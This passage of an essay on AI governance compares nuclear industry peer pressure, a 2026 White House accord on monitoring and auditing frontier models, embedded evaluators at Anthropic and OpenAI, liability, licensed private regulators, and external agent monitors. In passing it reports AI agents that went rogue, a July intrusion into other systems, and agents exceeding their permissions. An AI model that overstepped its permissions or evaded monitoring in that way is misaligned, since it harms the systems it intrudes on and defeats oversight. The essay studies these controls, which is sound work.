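This pressure failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania. The institute repeatedly criticised the plant, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the company's directors a damning letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because the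 regulator stood behind it.

The chemical industry shows what can happen without such a threat. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which initially had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. Poor performers may have joined to improve their reputations.

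AI companies have a similar reason to fear each other's accidents. But they compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in separate regions and lost nothing by sharing what they learned. The nuclear regulator could also close a plant, but no American agency licenses frontier models. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum shares safety research but does not inspect or grade its members. An institute like the nuclear operators' could oversee companies that joined it, but would do nothing about criminals or foreign governments.

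### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
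- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- outside auditors who assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes the company act on them

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also does not specify who may audit a company or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor could help a developer design its controls and then approve them, or agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but her criticism is right. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one had a much more thorough audit than the other.

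At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date. Auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

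In Mawson (2026), *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, the technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck compares AI companies policing themselves to a wolf guarding the henhouse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a scheme with outside auditors, but the companies choose those auditors. If a board ignored a bad audit, only a court or a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission could step in. The accord covers only its signatories, so it leaves out other developers, people who misuse AI, and states.

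### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have also promised to let outsiders work on their premises. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the July intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

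Anthropic and OpenAI both made this promise in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. The terms for METR's team at Anthropic differ considerably from those for Apollo Research's team at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the METR terms, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the Apollo terms.

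| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data, records and researchers |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | Anthropic cannot block a report but can ask to remove a few kinds of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
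| Explaining what is missing | Allowed | Allowed |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This safeguard is useful because readers can at least see where the company declined to answer.

None of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages, and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The company had also fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside investigators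 of the July attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

The other two assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He thinks the four assessors are good choices and is glad OpenAI invited them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

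Anthropic has a problem with independence too. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners can report to a supervisor with legal powers, whereas METR's main power is to publish. Publishing may embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, and it gives prosecutors and regulators evidence they would otherwise lack.

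Outsiders without access learn much less. By early October, the private Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents with AI agents since 2022, according to Mawson. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the July intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The state's count for one company is more than twice the database's count for all companies, though the two may use different definitions and a court has yet to test the state's claims.

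### Liability and insurance

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, and insurance spreads the cost. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. In the nineteenth century, some American mill owners insured each other against fire, inspected each other's mills and required precautions such as sprinklers, without needing a government inspector to tell them how.

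An AI insurer might similarly refuse to cover a developer that tested agents without isolating them from the internet. However, insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and AI's record is short and becomes less relevant with each new model. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. On average the insurer pays out $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will almost never exceed $200 million. But if every business uses the same model and the only risk is one fault that affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. The average is still $100 million a year, but few insurers could survive paying $10 billion at once.

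Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. American operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that limit. The public therefore insures the worst accidents without charging a premium, and the plants' safety depends largely on the nuclear regulator.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophes that nobody could compensate. He argues that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked much greater harm. Suppose the same carelessness would cause, on average, one $500 billion catastrophe for every hundred accidents costing $10 million each. A court would then add $5 billion to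 the damages for each small accident.

This would give a developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe, but the court would have to estimate the odds of an event that has never occurred. An award 500 times the harm might also fail on appeal, since the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. And if the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, the method would have had no chance to work.

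Liability depends on courts. It works best against companies, especially where laws such as California's AB 316 stop them from blaming the AI. The White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI. People who misuse AI are also liable, but often can't afford to pay damages. Foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments could let private companies do much of the regulating. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes this idea, called "regulatory markets", which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the required result, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the necessary tests and rules.

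Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey it. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and less burdensome ways to achieve the required result. If one failed to do so, the government could suspend its licence, and its customers would move to another.

Hadfield compares private AI regulators to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine or expel American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That body has no competitors, but she wants AI regulators to compete so that investors will pay for research into better testing. She argues that a government without the expertise to regulate AI directly may still be able to judge whether a private regulator gets results.

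A private regulator has a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage investments they rated, and gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share falls to zero if it loses its licence, and that public regulators are vulnerable to industry influence too.

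Her reply works for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as self-driving car accidents. It is weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's customers have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a lax regulator's have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 99.5% chance of a clean record, and the lax one a 95% chance. The government would probably see no difference, although one was ten times as dangerous. To tell them apart, it would have to examine the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to do without.

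Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, which would spread enforcement more widely. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had built and tested each model, and businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered one. If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model. The register would work on foreign developers that wanted to sell in the country, but would have less effect on a model used only by its developer, as in July.

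She accepts that the scheme depends on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. The scheme is designed for companies, and would reach misusers only through the safeguards companies put in their models. A state could refuse to take part.

### Building defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries that any body strong enough to control dangerous technology could become a danger itself. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow epidemics and software that is harder to hack. An air filter removes a virus whether a criminal, a careless company or a hostile state released it.

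Some companies are already building defences against AI agents. According to Mawson, Nvidia has launched a platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permissions. A business could use it without waiting for a government to act, but it would not protect other people from the agents of a business that chose not to use it.

Defences can work very well against ordinary crime. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found that electronic immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its own key, greatly reduced car theft in the Netherlands, even after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars. But the EU had made immobilisers compulsory in new cars. Many drivers would not have bought one otherwise, just as many landlords would not pay for air filters that mainly protect other people.

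Defences can also arrive too late. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that pace would be far too slow against a fast-spreading engineered virus. These defences also do little against a company or government that uses advanced AI to seize power.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if defences were not ready in time. He preferred to start with liability. In case that was not enough, he suggested building large AI computers so that they would stop running unless three international bodies all approved their operation every week. The approval would cover every machine, so the bodies could not use it to shut down one country's computers and spare another's. Governments would still have to make chip manufacturers install the shutdown mechanism, and they would have to stop owners from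 removing it.
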